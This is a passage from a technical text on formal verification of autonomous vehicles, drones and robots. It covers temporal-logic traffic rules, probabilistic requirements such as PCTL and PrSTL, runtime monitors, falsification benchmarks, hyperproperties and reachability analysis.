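Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 metres per second squared, b′ to 10.5 and the reaction time t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the formula requires a gap of about 11 metres, which is not strict. With a reaction time of one second, it would require about 32 metres, and presumably even more drivers would fail. The compliance rate depends partly on these parameters, which the statute does not supply.

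The perfect scores show that these formulas don't raise false alarms, as Maierhofer and colleagues observe, but not whether they would catch a real violation. No congestion occurred in the recordings, so every vehicle passed the emergency-lane rule vacuously. The rule against stopping did apply, but no vehicle stopped.

Esterle and colleagues dealt with this problem by measuring violations in two ways. They checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against LTL rules, and divided the time in violation first by the length of the whole recording and then by the time during which the rule applied. One rule requires a driver who changes lanes to leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind. About one in four lane changes broke this rule, but violations were negligible as a share of the whole recording because lane changes take up so little of it.

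Vacuous passes also made drivers at intersections look more compliant than they were. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) found that about 90 per cent of vehicles at two recorded German intersections complied with the stop-sign rule. But most of those vehicles never passed the stop sign. If fewer than half did, at least a fifth of the drivers who had to stop broke the rule.

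The formula may be partly to blame for these violations. It requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the stop line, so a driver who stops for two seconds violates it. The sign's legal description requires only that a driver "must stop and give way". Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff attribute the violations they saw to cars that rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line, and at least the rolling cars would violate the legal requirement too.

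Traffic law is sometimes incomplete or contradictory, so whoever writes the formula has to choose an interpretation. Esterle and colleagues found no definition of overtaking in the German regulations. Other researchers had defined it as changing lanes, passing and returning, but Esterle and colleagues defined it as passing alone because German courts do. They also found that the rule for merging in turn where a lane ends contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, so anyone formalizing both rules has to decide which takes priority.

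### Checks that expose a wrong formula

Esterle and colleagues report that replaying recordings exposed mistakes in their predicates, which they corrected step by step, though they don't say how many they found. They also suggest that if drivers seem to violate a rule nearly 100 per cent of the time it applies, the formula is probably wrong.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) followed up the capture-the-flag study by training people to read formulas through active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through the material themselves. Reading formulas remained difficult even with this training.

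Showing people example trajectories next to a formula seems more promising. Siu and colleagues propose this, as well as asking people to choose the valid formula from several, but they tested neither idea. Greenman and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they asked the 57 students whether a trajectory satisfied a formula, only about one answer in eight showed a misunderstanding, far below the error rate for writing formulas. They also think asking students for one trajectory that satisfies a formula and one that violates it might have prevented some mistakes. For instance, several students took a formula about what happens after a light turns red to mean that the light blinks forever, although a trajectory in which the light never turns red also satisfies the formula.

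Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff used example trajectories to test the formulas themselves. They built scenarios by hand for every intersection rule, because recordings may not contain the situations that matter. In one scenario, a car from the right fails to give way to a car with priority, while another car stops and waits. The formula must be false for the car that fails to give way and true for the one that waits. Such a test would catch a missing "always" if the offence happened after the first moment. It cannot pass vacuously, because the scenario contains a known offender, but it depends on the author thinking of the right offence to stage.

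## How is a limit on the probability of failure written?

Even a formula that correctly expresses "never collide" classifies only one trajectory at a time. A limit on how often collisions may happen needs an operator for probability. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a logic with such an operator in 1994, called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use a modern form of its notation, in which "the probability of a collision within 600 seconds is at most one in a million" becomes

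P≤0.000001 [ ◇[0,600] collision ].

| Part | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| P | The probability, over all trajectories from the current state, |
| ◇[0,600] | that at some step from 0 to 600 |
| collision | there is a collision |
| ≤0.000001 | is at most one in a million. |

The interval counts steps of the model, here one per second.

Other requirements use "until" with a time limit. For example, P≥0.95 [ ¬hazard U[0,100] goal ] means that with probability at least 0.95, a robot reaches its goal within 100 steps and stays out of the hazard until then.

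A formula that begins with P is a requirement on the trajectories taken together, so no single trajectory satisfies or violates it. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty.

### How a Markov chain gives trajectories a probability

PCTL formulas describe a model such as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose the airspace around a drone is either "clear" or "close". From "clear", the next state is "clear" with probability 0.9 and "close" with probability 0.1. From "close", the next state is "clear" with probability 0.8 and "collision" with probability 0.2.

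The probability that a trajectory begins clear, close, collision is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. This is the total probability of all trajectories with that beginning, however they continue. A drone that starts in "clear" can also collide within three steps through the sequence clear, clear, close, collision, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. No trajectory has both beginnings, so the probability of a collision within three steps is 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.038.

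The formula P≤0.05 [ ◇[0,3] collision ] is therefore true in the state "clear". It is false in the state "close", where the same calculation gives a probability of 0.216. A probability limit must therefore specify a starting state, or a distribution over starting states, as well as a number.

A limit on the probability of failure usually needs a time limit too. If this drone flies forever, it collides with probability 1, although one possible trajectory never collides. The same is true of any system whose chance of failing at each step never drops below some fixed positive number. Without the interval [0,600], such a system would violate every limit below 1.

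### Under every choice or under the best choice?

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain, such as the manoeuvres chosen by a drone's controller and by the pilot of the other aircraft. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid can go east or southeast from one of the squares. If it goes east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The model does not assign a probability to the robot choosing east.

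The probability of a collision has no single value until a strategy fixes the choices of action. A strategy selects an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. Each strategy determines a distribution over trajectories and therefore a probability of failure.

The usual convention is that a Markov decision process satisfies a limit only if the limit holds under every strategy. For an upper limit on the probability of failure, this means checking the highest failure probability that any strategy produces. Someone designing a controller needs only one strategy that meets the limit, so they check the lowest failure probability instead.

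The two can be far apart, especially if different people make the choices. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the probabilities of a collision are as follows:

| | Other aircraft stays level | Other aircraft climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone climbs | 0.0002 | 0.0050 |
| Drone descends | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

If the limit must hold for every choice by both aircraft, it fails, because both may climb. It holds easily when both make the best choice, but that depends on the other pilot staying level. Most people would want the drone to have some choice that meets the limit whatever the other pilot does. Descending is such a choice, with a probability of failure of at most 0.0008. Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse requirements like this with stochastic games, models in which different players control different choices.

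An alternative is to estimate from recorded traffic how often pilots climb and put those frequencies into the model. The other pilot's choice then becomes another random event. The result no longer covers pilots who behave differently from those recorded.

### Each step or the whole trajectory

A writer can put the probability operator around a whole temporal formula or inside it, and the two positions produce different requirements. Compare these limits for a system that runs for 1,000 steps:

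- At each step, the probability of a collision is at most 0.001.
- The probability of any collision in the trajectory is at most 0.001.

Suppose that the probability of a collision is exactly 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, and that there are 1,000 equally likely trajectories. In one case, a single trajectory is in collision at every step, say because the vehicles start in contact and never separate, and the other 999 have no collision. The probability of a collision at some step is then 0.001. In another case, trajectory 1 has a collision only at step 1, trajectory 2 only at step 2, and so on. One trajectory in 1,000 is still in collision at each step, but every trajectory has a collision at some step, so the probability is 1.

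If collisions at different steps are independent, the probability lies between these extremes:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.632.

A system with a 63.2 per cent chance of a collision can therefore meet the limit for each step.

PCTL offers a stricter way to limit each step, because it evaluates the inner probability from the state the system has reached:

P≥1 [ □(¬collision → P≤0.001 [ ○collision ]) ].

The formula is read as "With probability 1, whenever there is no collision, the probability of a collision at the next step is at most 0.001." It rules out the case in which every trajectory has a collision, because after 999 steps without one, the last trajectory would be certain to collide at the next step, and that probability of 1 is far above the limit. If a run starts without a collision, the probability of avoiding one at each further step is at least 0.999, so the probability of a collision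 within 1,000 steps is at most 63.2 per cent, which is still 632 times the limit on the whole trajectory.

### The union bound and what it costs

Engineers often want a limit on the whole trajectory but can only calculate with one step at a time. The union bound connects the two. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

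P(failure at some step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step n).

This holds whether or not the failures are related. To keep the probability of failure over a whole 1,000-step trajectory at or below 0.001, it is enough to keep the probability of failure at each step at or below 0.000001.

This makes the system more cautious than necessary. If failures at different steps are independent, the extra caution is tiny, because the probability of failure over the whole trajectory is 0.0009995, almost exactly the permitted 0.001. If the failures all coincide, that probability is only 0.000001, a thousandth of what is permitted. Real failures tend to cluster, because a car that is too close to a wall now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later.

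This caution makes a car keep a greater distance from obstacles. Suppose the car's estimate of its distance from a wall has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A limit of 0.001 at each step requires an estimated distance of about 3.1 metres, and a limit of 0.000001 requires about 4.8. If the engineer then divides the same drive into ten times as many steps, the union bound increases the 4.8 metres to about 5.2, although the road and the car are the same. A narrow street may not have room for any plan that satisfies the bound.

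The steps do not need equal shares of the allowed risk, since only the sum matters. A planner can allow more risk while the car squeezes past a parked van and less on the open road. *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of distributing risk that finds plans that score better on the planner's objective without increasing the overall risk.

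### Probabilistic versions of STL

PCTL as described here works with discrete states and steps. For real-valued signals, researchers have added probability to STL in several ways. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that some logics attach probabilities to predicates, while other work considers the probability that a whole STL formula holds.

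*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) introduces probabilistic STL (PrSTL), which attaches the probability to predicates, such as "with probability above 0.99, the drone is clear of the obstacle". The drone's sensors supply a probability distribution over the obstacle's position, which changes as more data come in. "Always", "eventually" and "until" keep their ordinary meanings. An "always" formula therefore limits the probability of failure at each moment but doesn't set a limit for the whole trajectory, as in the 1,000-step example.

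Jha and colleagues chose the same position for their chance-constrained temporal logic. They argue that perception gives information about a particular instant, while the timing parts of a mission, such as visiting places in a certain order, usually involve no uncertainty. This position also lets a computer translate such formulas into constraints that existing optimisation software handles. But the argument leaves out the connection between moments. If a camera's estimate of an obstacle's position is wrong now, it will often be wrong in the same way a second later, and the probability of hitting the obstacle at some point depends on how long such errors last.

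When a formula contains a probability, "not" can also apply either to the whole statement or to the event inside it. Jha and colleagues distinguish "it is not the case that the path is clear with probability at least 0.99" from "the path is blocked with probability at least 0.99". If the path is clear with probability 0.7, the first statement is true and the second is false. A car that must brake only "if the path is blocked with probability at least 0.99" may therefore drive on when there is a 30 per cent chance that something is in the way. A more cautious rule makes it brake unless the path is clear with probability at least 0.99.

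Other work limits the probability of violating the whole formula. Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control With Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, choose control actions so that a system with random disturbances satisfies an entire STL formula with high probability. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the probabilistic requirement with a stricter formula that contains no probabilities. The added strictness depends on a bound on how far random disturbances push the system off its undisturbed course.

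Putting P around the whole formula does not help if the calculation then treats each moment separately. Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, define a different logic that is also called PrSTL, for drones that search for hidden targets. They calculate the probability of "always" by multiplying the probabilities at each moment, which is correct only if the moments are independent. In one of their examples, a predicate has probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 at four successive moments, and the probability that it is true at least once comes out as

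1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.988.

If the predicate tends to be true or false at all four moments together, the real figure could be as low as 0.8. The rule for "and" also multiplies probabilities, so joining a formula of probability 0.8 to itself with "and" gives 0.64, even though the meaning hasn't changed.

### A nested requirement for a driverless car

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, describe a program that monitors probabilistic requirements while a system runs. They tested it on a simulated driverless car with a formula that has three parts. The car must always stay within 0.3 metres of its intended line, and it must always keep more than 5 metres from obstacles. The third part is

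□[0,60] P≥0.99 ( □[0,10] no collision ).

In words, the formula requires that at every moment of the next 60 seconds, the probability of going the following ten seconds without a collision is at least 99 per cent. The inner "always" is inside the probability operator, so the 1 per cent limit on the probability of a collision applies to a ten-second window as a whole. The outer "always" is outside the operator and applies that limit to each window separately. The formula covers 70 seconds, or seven windows end to end, so a car could meet it with a collision probability of almost 7 per cent over that time.

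Moving the operator to the front, as in P≥0.99 ( □[0,70] no collision ), would limit the total probability of a collision to 1 per cent. But it would also let the car get into a situation with a 50 per cent chance of a collision, provided this happened in fewer than 2 per cent of trajectories and the rest were safe enough. The nested version forbids that situation if the monitor updates the probability during the drive. Neither formula implies the other, and an engineer may reasonably want both.

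Quansah and Bonnah report a moment in a 15-minute simulated drive when the updating mattered. At a crowded intersection, the car was still within 0.3 metres of its line, but uncertainty about where pedestrians would walk had reduced the ten-second probability to 0.94, below the limit. The car slowed down and left more room, and the probability rose back above the limit within 1.8 seconds. The car hit no one but had still broken a requirement, and that result depended on the model of pedestrians.

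Their formal definition does not quite cover this use, because it defines the probability operator only at the start of a trajectory. It leaves open whether the probability at second 30 should take account of what has happened by then. They also credit their logic to Sadigh and Kapoor, who attach probability to predicates, not to whole formulas, so an engineer cannot tell from the name "PrSTL" alone what a limit applies to.

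In another test, on a simulated insulin pump, each part of the requirement begins with the probability operator. With probability at least 0.999, a patient's blood glucose must stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre for 24 hours, and the probability that it ever falls below 60 must be under 0.001. The second part adds almost nothing, because any day with a reading below 60 already violates the first part. If the first part holds, the probability of such a day is at most 0.001.

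A probability limit doesn't measure the margin by which a system meets it, either. Quansah and Bonnah assign the limit a robustness of plus infinity if the system meets it and minus infinity otherwise, so a system that just meets the limit gets the same score as one that is far safer. *Specification Mining and Robust Design under Uncertainty* (2019) proposes another language, stochastic temporal logic, with a robustness value that a design program can try to maximise, and applies the language to controllers for systems with random behaviour.

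### Per trajectory, per hour or per mile

The insulin limit is a probability per day. If days are independent and the probability of a bad day is exactly 0.001, the probability of at least one bad day in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31 per cent. A failure probability means little without the length of the trajectory, and people often state risks per hour or per mile instead.

The usual conversion assumes that failures happen at a constant average rate λ per hour, regardless of what has happened before. The probability of at least one failure in T hours is then

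1 − e^(−λT),

which is very close to λT when λT is small.

| Starting figure | Converted figure | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per 600 seconds | 6 in a million per hour | none |
| 6 in a million per hour | 1 in 10 million per mile | the car travels at 60 mph |
| 6 in a million per hour | 2 in 10 million per mile | the car travels at 30 mph |
| 1 in 100 per aircraft encounter | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | one encounter per 1,000 flight hours |

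The unit can change which of two systems looks safer. If two cars have equal risk per hour but one drives at half the speed of the other, the slower car has twice the risk per mile. The aircraft figure depends on how often encounters happen, and a simulation cannot measure this if every run starts with an encounter.

A rate also differs from a probability, because the expected number of failures keeps growing over time while the probability of at least one can never exceed 100 per cent. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, at 6 collisions per million hours, will have 0.6 collisions a day on average. Over ten days the average is 6 collisions, and the probability of at least one is about 99.8 per cent.

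The assumption of a constant rate is often the weakest part of the conversion. If a truck's collisions happen mostly at junctions, a rate per mile measured on motorways will understate its risk in a city, where junctions are more frequent. Counting failures per junction would avoid that error, but only if the junctions are similar.

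## What can a single trajectory prove or refute?

Whether a limit is expressed per hour or per junction, the evidence has to come from trajectories, and the smallest amount of evidence is one trajectory. If a delivery robot completes a run without a collision, that proves only that this run was acceptable, because people may stand in different places on the next one. If the robot does hit something, that refutes the claim that no possible trajectory fails, however many later runs succeed.

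A trajectory can refute a safety claim only for the system that produced it. A collision in a simulator refutes the claim for the simulated robot, but the real robot may behave differently. The claim must also cover the disturbances in the trajectory. A collision on an icy pavement does not refute a claim about indoor use.

### Beginnings that settle the question

The part of a trajectory up to a collision is enough to show that the trajectory violates "never collide". Logicians call this part a bad prefix, because no continuation can make the trajectory acceptable. Alpern and Schneider's safety properties are the specifications for which every failing trajectory has a bad prefix. The "bad thing" can also be something other than an accident. If a charging station has to serve drones in order of arrival, the bad prefix ends when a drone plugs in before one that arrived earlier.

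A good prefix is a finite beginning of a trajectory that guarantees the trajectory is acceptable, however it continues. For "the truck eventually reaches its depot", the part of the trajectory up to the truck's arrival is a good prefix. A specification is a co-safety property if every acceptable trajectory has a good prefix. If a trajectory meets a co-safety property or violates a safety property, an observer can therefore confirm this while the system is still running.

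### Monitors with three verdicts

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trajectory state by state and checks it against a formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart argue in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that monitors need more than two verdicts. Their monitors output "violated" after a bad prefix, "satisfied" after a good prefix, and "inconclusive" after any other prefix.

The junction rule (¬inside) U clear keeps a car out of a junction until the junction is clear. While the car waits at a blocked junction, the verdict is "undecided". If the car enters while it is still blocked, the verdict changes permanently to "violated". If the junction clears first, the verdict changes to "satisfied", whatever the car does afterwards. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to classify the waiting car as compliant or non-compliant before either event had happened.

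Bauer and colleagues build such a monitor from two machines. One tracks whether any continuation of the trajectory could still satisfy the formula, and the other tracks whether any could still violate it. The monitor reports "violated" once satisfaction is impossible and "satisfied" once violation is impossible, so it gives the verdict as soon as the trajectory determines it.

In the worst case, the number of states in the combined machine grows like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is more than four billion for n = 5. But when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for formulas from a public collection of software specifications, the useful monitors had only roughly as many states as their formulas had symbols.

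### Which formulas a monitor can decide

However, the monitors for 43 of the 97 formulas (44 according to a later passage of the same paper) were useless because each had a single state and could only output "undecided".

No finite beginning of a trajectory can prove or refute the patrol drone's rule □◇charging, "always eventually charging", because the drone may return to its charger after a month away or never charge again after charging this morning. Bauer and colleagues call a beginning ugly if no finite continuation of it is a good or bad prefix, so every beginning is ugly for this rule. They call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some other formulas.

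A monitorable formula may still be violated in ways that a monitor can't detect. Suppose the drone must never collide and must also keep returning to its charger. The combined formula is monitorable because, from any beginning, the drone could still crash and so produce a bad prefix. But the monitor can detect only a crash. If the drone stops charging forever, the verdict stays "undecided". *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes a looser definition, weak monitorability, for formulas that are worth monitoring even though some beginnings leave them undecidable.

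Deadlines remove much of the difficulty of judging a requirement from a finite trajectory. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a monitor for a safety property can output only "violated" or "undecided". This is true of □¬collision, which has no time limit, but a monitor for □[0,600]¬collision can output "satisfied" after 600 seconds without a collision. If the drone's rule requires a charge in every 24-hour period of a 30-day patrol, a monitor can likewise output "satisfied" by the end of a patrol that meets the rule.

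### Searching for a failure

A monitor waits for a failure to occur. Falsification tries to produce one, usually in a simulator and usually with robustness as a guide:

1. Choose a sequence of disturbances that the test allows.
2. Simulate the system with those disturbances.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting trajectory.
4. If the robustness is below zero, stop, because the trajectory is a failure. Otherwise, choose new disturbances that seem likely to lower it, and return to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

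One standard test problem is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose speed v must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

□[0,20](v < 120).

The disturbances are the positions of the throttle and brake. The robustness is 120 minus the car's top speed in those 20 seconds. If half throttle gives a top speed of 90, the robustness is 30. If more throttle raises the top speed to 110, the robustness falls to 10, so the search continues in that direction. A top speed of 121 gives a robustness of −1, and the search stops because a negative value means the car has violated the requirement.

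Tools differ mainly in step 4. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them in the latest round of an annual competition. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers also ran a baseline that picked inputs uniformly at random.

In the version of the speed problem where the pedals could move only every five seconds, random search found no failure in ten trials totalling 15,000 simulations. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in all ten trials, after about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier attempts, then simulates the inputs GPT-5 proposes. It found a failure on the first simulation in all ten trials.

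GLLMPro kept the benchmark's original signal names, and presumably "throttle" and "brake" were enough of a hint. The problem has also been public for about a decade, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. The advantage did not carry over to every problem, and Khandait and colleagues do not declare a winner. For one requirement on a line of five cars following each other, random search succeeded in all ten trials, after 37 simulations on average, while GLLMPro succeeded in only seven.

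Other people can check a reported failure. When the organisers reran the submitted inputs, they could not confirm some of the failures. The tool FalCAuN divides time into steps and can ignore what happens between them, so some of its failures did not occur in the full simulation. In another case, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool's inputs met this limit, but its output file rounded values just under 61.2 up to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them.

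### When the search finds nothing

No tool that reported results for a simulated steam condenser managed to violate its pressure requirement. Perhaps no failure exists, or perhaps every search missed it. Another requirement on the five cars shows how easily that happens. Its formula concerns the gap between the last two:

□[0,65]◇[0,30]□[0,5](gap ≥ 8).

At every moment of the first 65 seconds, a five-second period with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds. Random search again found no failures in 15,000 simulations, but CRLFal and another tool, ForeSee, each found failures in eight of ten trials, and the organisers confirmed the failures.

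An unsuccessful search doesn't give a failure probability either, because it doesn't draw its disturbances from the trajectory distribution. A guided search chooses each input based on earlier results. Even random search in the competition gave every permitted input an equal chance, although real drivers make some inputs more often than others.

Suppose the speed rule fails only if the throttle stays in the top tenth of its range and the brake in the bottom tenth for all four five-second periods. A uniform random draw would produce such an input about once in 100 million attempts, but a driver who joins a motorway every morning might well produce one each time.

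One tool in the competition, Part-X, estimates what share of the permitted inputs leads to failure, with lower and upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence. For the gap requirement, it found no failures and both bounds were zero, although other tools had found failing inputs. For another requirement on the same cars, Part-X found failures in all ten trials with restricted inputs, yet both bounds were still zero. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these numbers in depth. The share of failing inputs equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely in use.

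### The same failure from two different systems

One trajectory cannot settle whether a system meets a probability limit, even if it is drawn from the right distribution. In the earlier encounter between two aircraft, attentive pilots failed to respond to a warning with probability 0.01 and less attentive ones with probability 0.05. A near mid-air collision occurred only when the pilot did not respond, and the limit on failure was 2 per cent.

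Now suppose an investigator has one recording in which the pilot did not respond. The attentive pilots meet the limit and the others break it, but both groups can produce exactly this recording. Both can also produce any recording of a prompt response. The set of possible trajectories is the same for both groups, and only the probabilities differ. The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. (Every system meets a limit of 1, and a limit of 0 needs separate treatment.)

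The recording is still evidence, though it can't determine whether the system meets the limit. If the investigator was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the pilots were attentive, one missing response should lower that to about 64 per cent, because the less attentive group is five times as likely to fail to respond. A prompt response would raise it only to about 90.4 per cent, so a single failure can shift an opinion much more than a single success.

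### Requirements on a whole set of trajectories

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory of such requirements. It represents each system by a set of trajectories and defines a hyperproperty as a set of acceptable systems. Every ordinary specification, which is a set of acceptable trajectories, has an equivalent hyperproperty, but many hyperproperties cannot be checked by testing each trajectory separately.

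Their example is mean response time. Requiring a mean of less than 1 second in each run is an ordinary specification, but requiring it over all runs is not. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely runs with the same number of requests in each. In 99 runs the mean is 0.5 seconds, and in the other it is 10. The slow run violates the first requirement, but the overall mean is about 0.6 seconds, so the system meets the second. If every run were like the slow one, the system would violate both.

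Even a large collection of slow runs does not strictly refute the requirement on the overall mean because, as Clarkson and Schneider observe, the system might have another run with enough quick responses to bring the mean down. Similarly, ten observed failures do not strictly refute a limit on the failure probability, because there may be many more acceptable trajectories that nobody has seen. Evidence against such a limit therefore always carries some chance of error, and reducing that chance takes more trajectories.

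Some hyperproperties are easier to refute. Suppose a drone's public radio messages must not reveal its secret destination, so any two flights with the same public starting conditions must send the same messages. A single flight can't violate this requirement, but two such flights that send different messages do, and observing more flights can't undo the violation.

Hyperproperties also differ from ordinary specifications when engineers restrict a system. Removing some of the system's possible trajectories can make it exceed a probability limit, but can never make it violate an ordinary specification that it satisfied before. Suppose 5 of 1,000 equally likely trips end in failure, a probability of 0.5 per cent. If the operator cancels 900 easy motorway trips that would all have gone well, 5 of the remaining 100 fail. The probability rises to 5 per cent, although no trip has become more dangerous.

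A plain set of trajectories contains no probabilities, so a fair coin and a biased one have the same set. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, note that their formula for mean response time assumes equally likely trajectories and otherwise needs a probability measure on sets of trajectories. In the 2009 version, they encode extra information about a system in its states. Each state of a system with labelled steps includes the step's label, and they encode probabilities the same way, so a state in a coin's trajectory could be "heads, reached with probability 0.5". A recording of a real truck doesn't include such probabilities, which belong to the mathematical model.

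### Probability zero and impossibility

If a requirement limits the probability of failure to exactly zero, one failing trajectory may or may not refute it, depending on the model and the kind of specification.

In a Markov chain with finitely many states, a trajectory is possible if each of its steps has a probability above zero. For a safety property, the failure probability is zero exactly when no possible trajectory fails. If a possible trajectory fails, it has a bad prefix, whose probability is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Every continuation of that prefix also fails, so the failure probability is at least as large as the prefix's probability. For example, a bad prefix of ten steps, each with probability 0.1, makes the failure probability at least one in ten billion.

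The proof fails for liveness properties because they have no bad prefixes. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every toss could land tails, since each has probability 1/2 of doing so. But the probability of n tails in a row is (1/2)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The property "eventually heads" therefore has a failure probability of zero, even though one possible trajectory violates it.

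The equivalence can also fail for safety properties when states are continuous. In the earlier example, the system fails only at one exact wind speed, so every bad prefix contains that wind speed and therefore has probability zero.

Robustness helps separate such freak cases from ordinary ones. If a failing trajectory has a robustness clearly below zero, trajectories close enough to it also fail. Suppose also that small changes in the disturbances that produced it cause only small changes in the trajectory, and that the disturbance model gives every small region around those disturbances a positive probability. Then a whole region of disturbances leads to failure, so the failure probability is above zero. If a system that responds this smoothly fails only at one exact wind speed, its robustness there is exactly zero, so the argument does not apply. The argument also does not automatically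 apply to a controller that switches abruptly between modes, because a tiny change in a sensor reading may produce a completely different trajectory.

### One long trajectory

Although one trajectory usually provides little evidence about probabilities, a long one may contain the same situation thousands of times, and each occurrence can serve as a trial. In a finite Markov chain where every state can be reached from every other, the fraction of visits to a state that are followed by a particular next step converges, with probability 1, to the probability of that step as the trajectory gets longer.

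A monitor of a probabilistic property can use this fact to estimate a probability by counting. The monitor that Quansah and Bonnah tested on a simulated car instead took its probabilities from a model of where pedestrians would walk. Suppose a warehouse robot has to brake within two seconds after an obstacle appears, and the limit on late braking is 0.5 per cent of obstacles. During a month of continuous operation, it meets 10,000 obstacles and brakes late for 12 of them, or 0.12 per cent. If the obstacles are independent and alike, a rough 95 per cent interval for the true rate is 0.05 to 0.19 per cent, well below the limit.

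The three-verdict monitor for "always brakes within two seconds" would output "violated" from the first late response onward. A three-verdict monitor for the long-run rate would be no more useful. It would output "undecided" forever, because any finite record could continue with a much higher or lower rate. Counting can give a useful answer only if we accept some chance that the answer is wrong.

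Counting late responses also measures the rate per obstacle, which is different from the probability that a month-long trajectory contains a late response. At 0.12 per cent per obstacle, that probability is almost 1. Counting works only for failures that the robot survives. A collision that destroys the robot ends the trajectory, so the record contains at most one such collision.

The situations also have to recur. Suppose an operator permanently assigns each robot at random to one of two halls. Robots never brake late in one hall, but brake late for 10 per cent of obstacles in the other. The average rate over both halls is 5 per cent, but over a long run a single robot's rate will approach either 0 or 10 per cent.

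Conditions must also stay stable. The 12 late responses might consist of 2 among the first 5,000 obstacles and 10 among the last 5,000, because the brakes are wearing out. The average rate would then be 0.12 per cent, but the recent rate would be 0.20 per cent and might still be rising. A monitor that counts only the last 1,000 obstacles would detect the change sooner, but at these rates its estimate would be based on only one or two late responses.

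## How can a requirement be proved from a model of the system?

A record of 10,000 obstacles leaves out every situation that the robot did not meet. A mathematical model can cover those situations because it describes what may happen next from every state. Engineers can then calculate with whole sets of states, or with probabilities over them, instead of running trajectories one at a time. What they prove is true of the model, and it applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches the robot.

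### Reachable states

The requirement holds on all trajectories if the system cannot reach an unsafe state from any permitted starting state. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a reachability analyser as a program that returns either a proof that no unsafe state is reachable or a trajectory that leads to one.

In a model with finitely many states, the analyser can list the starting states, add every state reachable in one step from a state on the list, and repeat until nothing new appears. In the earlier drone model, "clear" leads to "close" and "close" leads to "collision", so the claim that the drone never reaches "collision" is false. If the list had stopped growing before "collision" appeared, the claim would hold for trajectories of any length.

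Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the analyser has to work with sets such as "all positions between 2 and 5 metres". Computing these sets exactly is often impossible for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car's change from cruising to emergency braking. Ravi and Shyamasundar note in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems* that the problem is undecidable even for a subclass of linear hybrid systems, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

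Suppose two drones hover 10 metres apart, and every second a gust pushes both of them the same distance in the same direction, by up to 3 metres. Their separation never changes. A simple analysis might keep a separate range of positions for each drone, in metres along the line between them:

| Second | Drone A | Drone B | Smallest separation in the computed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
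| 1 | −3 to 3 | 7 to 13 | 4 |
| 2 | −6 to 6 | 4 to 16 | 0 |

After two seconds the ranges overlap, and the analyser reports a possible collision. This is a false alarm, because the computed set includes the case where both drones are at 5 metres, but no gust moves A forwards and B backwards at the same time. An analysis that tracked the separation between the drones would not raise the alarm.

The same analysis cannot miss a collision that is possible in the model. The computed set starts with every possible initial state of the model, and at each step the analyser adds every state that could follow from those already in the set. If the set contains no unsafe state, no trajectory of the model reaches one. If it does contain an unsafe state, the model may or may not be able to reach it, so *Divide and Conquer* (2017) notes that over-approximation can prove a model safe but cannot prove it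 unsafe. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) adds that the computed sets may include whole branches of behaviour that the model never follows. When the analysis finds a possible failure, engineers can repeat it with tighter sets or use falsification to look for an actual failing trajectory.

Simplifying a set can take longer than computing the next one. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) follows a system with two state variables for 15 steps. Computing each new set took about 5 milliseconds, but the description of the set became more complicated at each step, so the program had to replace it with a simpler, slightly larger set every three steps. It made four of these replacements, which took an average of 49 seconds each.

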